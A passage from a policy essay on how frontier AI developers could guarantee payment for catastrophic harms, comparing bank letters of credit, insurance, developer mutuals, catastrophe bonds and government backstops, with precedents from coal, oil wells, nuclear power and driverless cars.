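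Operators have also avoided the cost of plugging wells by transferring them to other companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue. The wells then produce about as much as similar ones, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer might similarly sell an ageing model to a company with few assets. A security rule should therefore keep the seller's guarantee in force until the buyer has provided its own.

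### Coal mines and the companies' own promises

Under a 1977 federal law, a coal company can't start mining until it provides a bond for the cost of restoring its land. It can use a surety bond, or collateral such as a letter of credit. If the company hasn't replaced a letter of credit at least 30 days before it expires, federal rules require the regulator to collect the money. The law also lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, if the company passes a financial test. A company could pass, for example, with an A rating or with a net worth of at least $10 million and moderate debts.

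Self-bonds cost almost nothing, so the largest companies used them heavily. Then coal prices fell and the companies could not carry the debts they had taken on to buy rivals. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Wyoming held self-bonds from all three. In each bankruptcy it negotiated a high-priority claim to part of the money:

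| Company | Self-bonds in Wyoming | High-priority claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | About $411 million | $61 million |
| Arch Coal | About $486 million | $75 million |
| Peabody Energy | About $728 million | $127 million |

Together these claims covered about 16 percent of what the companies had promised.

Wyoming tried to get better security from Alpha. In May 2015 it told the company that it no longer passed the financial test for self-bonding and had 90 days to replace its self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. By the time a company fails such a test, sureties and banks can see the same accounts and will want cash that the company doesn't have. Peabody had kept its self-bonds by relying on the accounts of a subsidiary that looked financially healthier than the group.

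The state avoided a large bill because the mines were still worth running. The companies or their successors kept mining, and agreed to replace the self-bonds, mostly with surety bonds, as they left bankruptcy. Land elsewhere has fared worse. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes dozens of "zombie" mines in Kentucky and decades in which companies tried to delay or abandon their duty to restore land.

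The coal industry is the best warning against excusing rich AI developers from bank guarantees if they pass a financial test. Anthropic has enough cash today to pass almost any test a legislature wrote, but a test based on current cash would not count its commitments to pay for computing. Mining companies weaken over months as the coal price falls, whereas an AI developer could cause a catastrophe the day after passing its test.

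### Driverless cars in California

Since 2012, California has required manufacturers to provide financial security before testing cars driven by AI on public roads. A manufacturer must have $5 million of insurance, a surety bond for that amount, or proof that it can cover the sum itself. The law doesn't mention bank guarantees. A $5 billion guarantee for a frontier AI developer would be a thousand times the amount California requires.

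One injury has probably cost more than the required sum. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. She could collect because General Motors, a very large carmaker, owned Cruise.

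The accident did far more damage to Cruise than the settlement did. California suspended its permits three weeks after the accident, when officials accused it of withholding part of the video. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors said it would no longer fund the robotaxi business. A bank that had guaranteed Cruise on its own would have seen its customer lose its business within weeks of a single injury. The same could happen to a bank that guarantees a frontier developer, even if the accident is not a catastrophe.

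One advantage of driverless cars for a guarantor is that their risk can be measured per mile. In 2024 the robotaxi company Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. They found that the driverless cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. An insurer can use evidence like this to charge by the mile. No single unit of use measures the danger across everything a frontier model does, which includes writing software, answering medical questions and running other companies' machinery.

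### How frontier AI compares

| Industry | Limit on what the operator owes | Record of losses | Number of operators | Would an accident ruin whoever has to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tankers | Yes, by size of ship | Decades of spills | Thousands of ships | Often, if the owner has only one ship |
| Nuclear power | Yes, about $16.3 billion per accident for the whole industry | Only one costly American accident | 95 large reactors | Seldom, because other owners pay most of it |
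| Texas oil wells | No, only on the security | Thousands of operators' records | 8,235 in Boomhower's revenue data | Many operators are too poor even to plug their wells |
| Coal mines | No, but engineers can estimate the cost | Many restored mines | Hundreds | The danger is falling coal prices, not accidents |
| Driverless cars | No, only on the security | Millions of miles | A few dozen | Possibly, without a rich parent |
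| Frontier AI | None under the ARCH bill | No catastrophe yet | About five | Quite likely, for a developer without a rich parent |

A legislature can make a bank guarantee possible by fixing the amount of the guarantee and leaving the developer's liability unlimited, as Texas and California do. But limiting liability makes the bank much more likely to get its money back. Suppose a developer with $60 billion and no other debts causes $100 billion of harm, and its bank has issued a $10 billion guarantee without collateral. With unlimited liability, the developer pays every creditor 60 cents on the dollar, so the bank loses $4 billion and victims receive $64 billion in all. If the law limits liability to $20 billion, the developer survives and repays the bank in full, but victims receive only $20 billion.

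Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends the nuclear model for frontier AI, with strict liability for developers alone, a cap on the amount they owe and compulsory insurance. Trout argues that a cap well above what the developer could pay costs victims little, because bankruptcy would limit their compensation anyway. In the example, that cap would have to exceed $60 billion, which is too high to save the developer or its bank. A $20 billion cap would reassure the bank but cost victims $44 billion in compensation. A legislature should therefore be wary of a low cap meant mainly to attract guarantors.

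The lack of past losses is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Insurers covered reactors in 1957 with almost no experience of accidents, but they offered only $60 million. Arceneaux and colleagues put $60 million in 1965 at about $487 million in 2019 prices, and the insurance available for a site is now $500 million. Private insurers have therefore not increased their cover much in real terms, even though no accident in six decades has exceeded the first layer. Frontier developers should probably expect guarantors to be similarly willing to start early but slow to increase the amount.

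AI accidents are also more varied than those in any of these industries. A tanker's main danger to outsiders is spilled oil, and engineers have spent seventy years studying how reactors can fail. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI's many uses create a much wider and constantly changing range of risks, and that responsibility may be divided among companies in several countries. A guarantor could cover only a few kinds of harm, such as attacks on power grids, but victims of other harms would then have no guarantee.

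The small number of developers is a harder problem to solve. Sharing $15 billion among 95 reactors costs $158 million per reactor, but sharing it among five developers would cost $3 billion per developer. One of those five would have caused the accident and might be unable to pay.

Several developers could also get into financial trouble at the same time, as the coal companies did. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors, including those the tsunami had not hit. If one developer's accident led governments to suspend similar models everywhere, banks with letters outstanding for several developers might find them all short of cash, even though only one had harmed anyone.

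## Banks compared with insurers, industry pools and other backers

Texas drillers became more careful once they had to persuade somebody to guarantee their clean-up costs. Guarantees could have the same effect in frontier AI only if the guarantor could tell a careful developer from a careless one and stood to lose enough in an accident to make checking worthwhile. Banks, insurers, rival developers and governments differ greatly in both respects.

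### Making a lender pay for its borrower's accidents

In the 1990s, after American courts began to make lenders pay for their borrowers' pollution, economists studied how banks influence accidents. CERCLA, a 1980 law, makes the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up. It exempts lenders that hold the site as security and take no part in managing it, but courts disagreed about how much involvement would end the exemption. *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) describes a 1985 case in which the court held Mellon Bank liable but not two other lenders, which had supervised the polluter less closely. In the later *Fleet Factors* case, the court held the lender liable because its part in the borrower's finances gave it the ability to influence the rest of the business.

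The judge in *Fleet Factors* expected that lenders who might have to pay for pollution would investigate their borrowers' waste systems and insist on better ones. But a lender could also conclude that it was safer not to investigate. In 1996 Congress narrowed lenders' liability to cases where they actually take part in management.

Even a lender that can't avoid liability may not make its borrower more careful. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, modelled a lender, a possible victim, and a firm whose owner may be unable to pay for an accident. Making the lender liable can lead to more accidents, because the lender charges more interest to cover its risk, which leaves the owner with less to lose in an accident.

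Suppose a small firm keeps $300 million after repaying its lender in a year without an accident, and nothing in a year with one. A precaution costing $13 million would cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 percent. The owner takes it, because avoiding that risk is worth 5 percent of $300 million, or $15 million, to the owner. Now suppose the law makes the lender pay for the $1 billion of damage an accident would cause. Even if the lender expects the owner to be careful, it needs about $53 million of extra interest in each accident-free year to break even. The owner then has only $247 million to lose, so the precaution is worth $12.4 million and the owner skips it, leaving the chance of an accident at 10 percent instead of 5.

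Pitchford found that partial liability for the lender works best. Requiring the owner to put in a minimum amount of equity is equally efficient, though partial liability can get more of the lender's money to the victim. A letter of credit for a fixed sum resembles partial liability.

The perverse effect should also be much weaker for a rich developer. A 1.5 percent fee on a $5 billion letter of credit is $75 million a year, which hardly changes what Anthropic has to lose. Pitchford (2001), replying to critics, accepted that deep pockets and bargaining power on the creditor's side reduce the effect.

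Boyer and Laffont (1994), in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, a paper they published in final form in 1997, asked how the answer depends on what the bank can see. Their firm has no money of its own and needs a loan in each of two periods. It can choose to take care, which costs it something and makes an accident less likely. An accident would do more damage than the firm could earn in its best period. They compared three cases:

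| What the bank can observe | If the bank must pay for all the damage | If it must pay for part |
|---|---|---|
| Both profit and care | The right amount of care and of lending | No need for a limit |
| Care, but not profit | Too little lending | Better, but may fall short of the best attainable result |
| Profit, but not care | Too little lending, and often too little care as well | The best attainable result for a valuable project; a less valuable one also needs a subsidy |

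A frontier developer most resembles the last row of the table. Anyone can now read Anthropic's accounts, but a bank has no easy way to find out how well its engineers tested an AI model. A bank with unlimited liability might then refuse to deal with developers at all, without making the ones it did accept much safer. The theoretical model assumes a firm with no equity, so it exaggerates the problem for a developer with $200 billion in cash. It is a much better description of a developer that has spent its cash.

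Liability may also change what a bank does after an accident. *Environmental Risks: Should Banks Be Liable?*, a later study, found that liable banks more readily agree to refinance the firm. A bank that has paid $5 billion to a developer's victims may likewise prefer to keep the developer in business, since a company that is still operating is more likely to repay it.

### Who would check the model

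The legal scholar Avery Katz, in *An Economic Analysis of the Guaranty Contract* (1999), argued that guarantees are useful when the guarantor can monitor a debtor more cheaply than the creditor can. For example, a bank may have money to lend to a small company but know little about what the company's managers are doing. If the company's owner guarantees the loan, the bank can lend the money and rely on the owner to monitor the managers.

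The victims of an AI accident become the developer's creditors, but they had no way to monitor the developer beforehand. Almost any guarantor would monitor it better than they could. Banks specialize in monitoring cash, debts and covenants, so a bank would be good at noticing that a developer was running out of money but poor at noticing that a model was dangerous.

A bank could pay experts to examine a developer's model. METR, Apollo Research and a British government institute already have methods for testing whether models have dangerous abilities or behave as intended. It is less clear whether a bank would want to pay for this, since the developer has to repay whatever the bank pays out under the guarantee.

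Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $2 billion of harm this year, and a precaution would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $20 million. A solvent developer with a letter of credit gets the whole benefit, because it must reimburse its bank after an accident. If the developer would fail after only one in a hundred such accidents, and the bank would then lose 60 percent of what it paid out, the precaution reduces the bank's expected loss by only $120,000. That saving would hardly cover the cost of a serious examination of the model.

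If an insurer covered the whole $2 billion, the precaution would save the insurer $20 million and the developer nothing, unless the insurer noticed it and lowered the premium. A letter of credit therefore preserves a solvent developer's own incentive to take precautions, while insurance makes that incentive depend on the insurer's judgment. For accidents that the developer could pay for, the letter is probably safer unless the insurer is very good at noticing and pricing precautions.

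Catastrophes are different because they may ruin the developer. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, and the developer could not survive one. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $100 million a year, but it would save a bank with an unsecured $5 billion letter only $3 million and an insurer with a $500 million policy only $500,000. In this example, the bank has more reason to monitor than the insurer because it has promised more, but neither has nearly enough reason to do so.

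### When insurers reduce harm

Insurers have sometimes made dangerous industries safer and sometimes made them more careless. Trout (2025) tries to explain why in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and applies the explanation to frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if developers had to buy insurance, though according to the article the company did not pay for the research. Rajiv Dattani, who has proposed a mutual insurer for frontier developers, co-founded the company.

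Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only if something was already making the industry too careless and insurers do enough inspecting, pricing and research to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The homeowner gains only part of the benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains most of it.

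Developers might be careless if they are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they would owe. To test whether they are, Trout needed a sum large enough to matter but small enough for insurers to pay. The largest single liability policies cover a few billion dollars, and some companies combine several, but Trout found none with more than $20 billion of cover in total. Trout therefore asks whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt the developer.

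Using figures from mid-2025, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would easily survive. Many of the start-ups plausibly would not, though Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise more money from investors. Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, which the company now earns in less than two weeks. Anthropic would easily survive today, though perhaps not after a few more years of computing bills. It is less certain that OpenAI would survive.

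Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the main problem with developers' incentives, and was surprised to conclude that other problems are at least as serious. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results. A catastrophe caused by one developer would damage the reputation of them all, but that developer would bear only part of the damage. Founders may also be overconfident. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

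Bank guarantees, like cash requirements, may do little to change the decisions of a chief executive who is racing to build what may be the most important technology in history, even if the developer would have to repay the bank $5 billion. The Texas evidence comes mostly from tiny firms, so it does little to settle the question. Someone who could withhold a guarantee until the developer fixed a specific fault might have more influence than the size of the debt would.

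### A narrow insurance mandate

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. A broad mandate would require many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete to sell it, learn the right price from claims as they came in, and do little to prevent catastrophes. The narrow mandate that Trout prefers would require only the few frontier developers to carry cover, at least about $2 billion each, and only for named catastrophic risks. Insurers would need a strong financial rating and could not exclude critical infrastructure failures or bioweapon attacks.

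Developers could not use a pure captive, which is an insurer that covers only the business that owns it. A captive has no reason to be stricter than its parent wants, and the premium stays within the same group. Trout objects for the same reason to letting a developer just hold a minimum amount of financial assets.

A letter of credit backed entirely by the developer's cash has much the same weakness as a captive insurer, because the bank has nothing at risk. If a legislature banned captives but accepted fully collateralized letters in place of insurance, the largest developers could still avoid outside scrutiny. A letter without collateral puts an outsider's money at risk, though the outsider is a bank rather than an insurer.

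The narrow mandate would probably require more cover than insurers now want to sell. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. There may be no sellers of cover much above $500 million. By comparison, cyber insurance usually costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. A bank might charge as little as 1.5 percent for a letter of credit, but the developer also has to repay the bank for any claims it pays, so this fee isn't directly comparable to an insurance premium.

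Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If developers refused, governments could threaten to make commercial insurers form a joint pool, which would charge more. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses because members bear the cost of each other's accidents and know their own industry. Specialist insurers that are not mutuals can also prevent losses. The insurers' pool for nuclear reactors, for example, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants, and the results affect each owner's premium.

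A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have only five or so members to share its losses. If it promised each member $2 billion of cover and had $1 billion of its own capital, a single $2 billion claim would use up that capital and leave it to collect the other $1 billion from members or reinsurers. Its main advantage would be its knowledge of the industry.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

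Insurers have tried for more than two decades to judge how safe their customers' computer systems are, without much success. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers would struggle even more with AI.

Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so cyber insurers had little idea how often attacks happened or what they cost. Past claims were also a poor guide, because attackers changed their methods. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and had to double or triple many customers' premiums. AI incidents may be even harder to count, because AI's role can stay hidden.

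Insurers were not much better at judging individual customers. They generally relied on questionnaires, which missed important details of how a company had set up its defences, and they based premiums mostly on revenue and industry. A company that improved its security might therefore pay no less. Brokers and customers resisted more intrusive inspections, and insurers that insisted on them risked losing business to competitors. Even after an attack, insurers often didn't learn which precautions had failed, because lawyers preferred not to record anything that could be used in a lawsuit.

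Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers dealing with AI are more likely to reduce their customers' legal liability than to reduce the underlying danger. They would rather have governments require developers to report incidents and safeguards, which would eventually give insurers information they can use.

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price one developer's technology against another's, but has two main replies. First, insurers can refuse cover unless the customer adopts a particular safeguard, as some cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. Second, even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's business makes the developer pay something towards future catastrophes, which may discourage it from releasing models too quickly or widely.

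Insurers could influence developers more through the conditions they attach to cover than through premiums, as long as someone knows which conditions to set. Premiums that only roughly reflect risk would have little effect on a developer as large as Anthropic. A $2 billion policy at 10 percent would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and few companies would delay a major release to save part of that.

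A cyber insurer with thousands of customers cannot send engineers to each of them, but a specialist insurer covering five AI developers could keep a team at every one, which makes AI easier to inspect in this respect. The specialist would also face less pressure to be lenient if the law left the developers no other insurer to choose.

Much of the criticism of insurers applies equally to banks, which would also worry about losing a developer that pays them to handle its share sales. Banks' ignorance of AI risk matters less while the developer is solvent, because it has to repay whatever they pay out under a guarantee.

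### What developers can buy now

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurance might not cover a catastrophe, and that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise.

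The warning in the prospectus is believable, even though companies have good reason to list remote dangers because shareholders can sue over omitted risks. Trout puts the capital available to American property and liability insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so together they could in principle survive a $100 billion loss. But the same capital has to cover hurricanes, house fires and car crashes, and no insurer would risk much of it on one developer.

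Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion that the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. A major AI accident could lead to much larger claims. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses or legal claims. If an accident led to large claims under these indemnities, the parties holding them might compete with injured people for the same assets.

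Ordinary business insurers are withdrawing from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Older policies may still cover everyday errors by AI systems, but Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, one of the harms that would count as catastrophic under the ARCH bill.

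A few specialists sell cover for AI. In 2025, Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for businesses whose AI tools make costly mistakes. This policy is much more useful to a shop with a faulty chatbot than to people harmed by a frontier model. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. As of early December 2026, no insurer appears to have announced a $2 billion catastrophe policy for a frontier developer.

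### Rival developers

A frontier developer's competitors have money and understand the technology, so they might be better guarantors than an insurer or a bank. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. Many American states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers help pay the customers of one that fails.

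Each developer's share of a failed rival's unpaid damages would depend on the developer's riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If a developer failed and left $40 billion of damages unpaid, and the formula gave its four rivals shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they would pay $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion. Developers that faced such bills would have reason to inspect each other, share safety tools and agree on common precautions. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law in case courts saw those agreements as collusion.

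A developer might take more risks if its rivals had to pay for the resulting harm. Friedman's main answer to this objection is that rivals would pay only after the developer had run out of money. But letting a developer fail could be a mistake if it was about to make an important safety discovery, or if a more reckless company might buy its technology. Friedman would therefore consider making rivals pay sooner, perhaps as a loan that the developer must repay. The rivals would then be in much the same position as a bank that had issued a letter of credit.

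The formula is weaker than the rest of the proposal. It bases each developer's share on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big the developer is. A developer that doubled its safety testing would therefore owe the same share as before, even if its rivals noticed the improvement.

The main weakness of Friedman's plan is that rival developers might receive their bills just as a general suspension of frontier models stopped their revenue. Letters of credit could help by guaranteeing each developer's share in advance, as they may for nuclear reactors, but a bank would need a maximum amount. The plan has no natural limit, and the catastrophes that motivate it are very large. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

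### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also take on the risk directly. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would pay into a separate company, which would hold the money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the money would go towards damages and the investors would lose some or all of it. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended.

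Unlike a letter of credit, such a bond is funded from the start, so victims don't depend on a bank's survival. The investors also bear the loss, so nobody has to recover money from a ruined developer.

This kind of bond is expensive, however. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year, and would want an extra return of four to six times that because the risk is so uncertain. The developer would pay a total of 10 to 14 percent a year, or $50 million to $70 million on a $500 million bond, of which only $10 million is for expected losses.

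The initial sums would be small. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds of about $350 million to $500 million. The proposal suggests that the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Developers could easily afford ten times the initial payments, so the limit is how much risk investors would accept.

The main weakness of catastrophe bonds for AI is that investors could lose money on the bonds and their shares at the same time. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, so hurricane bonds help investors who own shares to diversify. An AI catastrophe would probably make AI shares fall sharply. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would want a higher return from the developer to cover the cost.

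The bond would also need a trigger, which involves the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as a letter of credit. Under the proposal, the money would move into escrow after a measured technical failure and be released once a court confirmed liability. The yearly return would vary with an independent safety rating to encourage care. No such rating exists yet, though it would be just as useful to banks and insurers.

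### Parents and governments

By Katz's reasoning, a rich parent company is an excellent guarantor. It can see the test results, replace the managers and delay a release, which no bank or insurer could do without a special contract. It also has to pay for accidents it fails to prevent. The main weakness of parent guarantees is that two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have no parent company. Requiring guarantees only from developers with parents would leave out the companies most likely to run short of money.

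A government can guarantee larger sums than any company and will still exist in twenty years. It is also likely to pay after a large catastrophe whether or not it has promised to. Its main weakness as a guarantor is that taxpayers bear the loss, and a developer that expects this has less reason to be careful.

Trout suggests that the government charge developers for this protection in advance, at a price that reflects their risk. The charge would work like a tax on dangerous activity and could fund safety research. But officials would find the price as hard to set as insurers do, and would face lobbying to keep it low. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress instead created a federal terrorism programme that shares insurers' largest losses and can recoup part of the cost afterwards through surcharges on policyholders. This avoids guessing the risk, but the surcharge falls on companies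 that did nothing wrong.

### A layered scheme

These backers could share the cost, each taking the part it handles best. Suppose a law required five frontier developers each to provide the following:

- $500 million of its own cash in trust, which pays first
- $500 million of catastrophe insurance, about the most that Trout thinks insurers would sell
- a $4 billion letter of credit, payable if its own model causes more than $1 billion of harm, or if a rival's does and the rival cannot pay

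The five letters together would provide $20 billion. The government would pay any damages beyond that and take over the victims' claims against the responsible developer. The cash in trust works like an insurance deductible, so the developer still pays for smaller accidents itself. The insurer pays the next layer of losses, which gives it a reason to inspect the model. The bank could make its letter conditional on the insurance staying in force, and so rely partly on inspections it could not do well itself.

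Suppose a model causes $2 billion of harm and its developer stays solvent. The trust and the insurer pay $500 million each, and the bank pays $1 billion, which the developer reimburses within days. Counting the money it put in the trust, the developer has then paid $1.5 billion and the insurer has paid the rest, so rivals and taxpayers pay nothing.

Now suppose the harm is $100 billion and the developer fails. The trust and the insurer again pay $500 million each. The developer's bank pays its full $4 billion. The rivals' banks pay $16 billion, and the rivals reimburse them. The government pays the remaining $79 billion.

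The amount the government recovers depends on the assets the developer has left. Suppose the developer has $30 billion in assets and owes $37 billion to suppliers and ordinary lenders. The government claims another $79 billion, and the bank, which holds no collateral, claims $4 billion. If the law bars the rivals from claiming until the government has its money back, the claims total $120 billion and each creditor receives 25 cents on the dollar. The government recovers $19.75 billion and the bank $1 billion.

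The table shows who pays the victims and who has borne the cost once everyone has recovered what they can:

| Billions of dollars | $2 billion harm: pays victims | $2 billion harm: finally bears | $100 billion harm: pays victims | $100 billion harm: finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cash in trust | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Insurer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer's bank | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
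| Four rivals, through their banks | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 79 | 59.25 |
| Developer's other assets | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20.75 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

The suppliers and ordinary lenders would also lose $27.75 billion of what the developer owed them. The table leaves out this loss because it is not part of the harm to victims.

After the $100 billion catastrophe, the letters contribute most by securing $16 billion from rivals. Each rival's bank has a good chance of being repaid, because its customer's own model caused no harm. But if governments suspended all frontier models and a rival failed too, that rival's bank could lose most of its $4 billion.

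Developers could probably afford the scheme. At a 10 percent premium, the insurance would cost each of them $50 million a year. The letter would cost at least $60 million at a 1.5 percent fee, and probably more because a rival's accident could also trigger it. Keeping cash in trust would cost another $25 million if it earned 4 percent while new borrowing cost 9 percent. The total of $135 million is about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's current yearly revenue.

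Finding enough banks is again the harder part. Each $4 billion letter would need about 17 banks if they took shares as large as those in Switch's deal. Many banks would have to join several syndicates, and a catastrophe could require payment on all five letters within days.

Taxpayers bear almost three-fifths of the $100 billion, and the costs counted so far include no advance charge to the developer for that risk. If each developer had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of such a catastrophe, a fair charge for the government's part would be about $59 million a year. At 1 percent it would be more than $590 million, over four times the cost of everything else in the scheme. Nobody yet knows which probability is closer to the truth, so a legislature would have to set the charge without good evidence, and developers would argue for the lower one.
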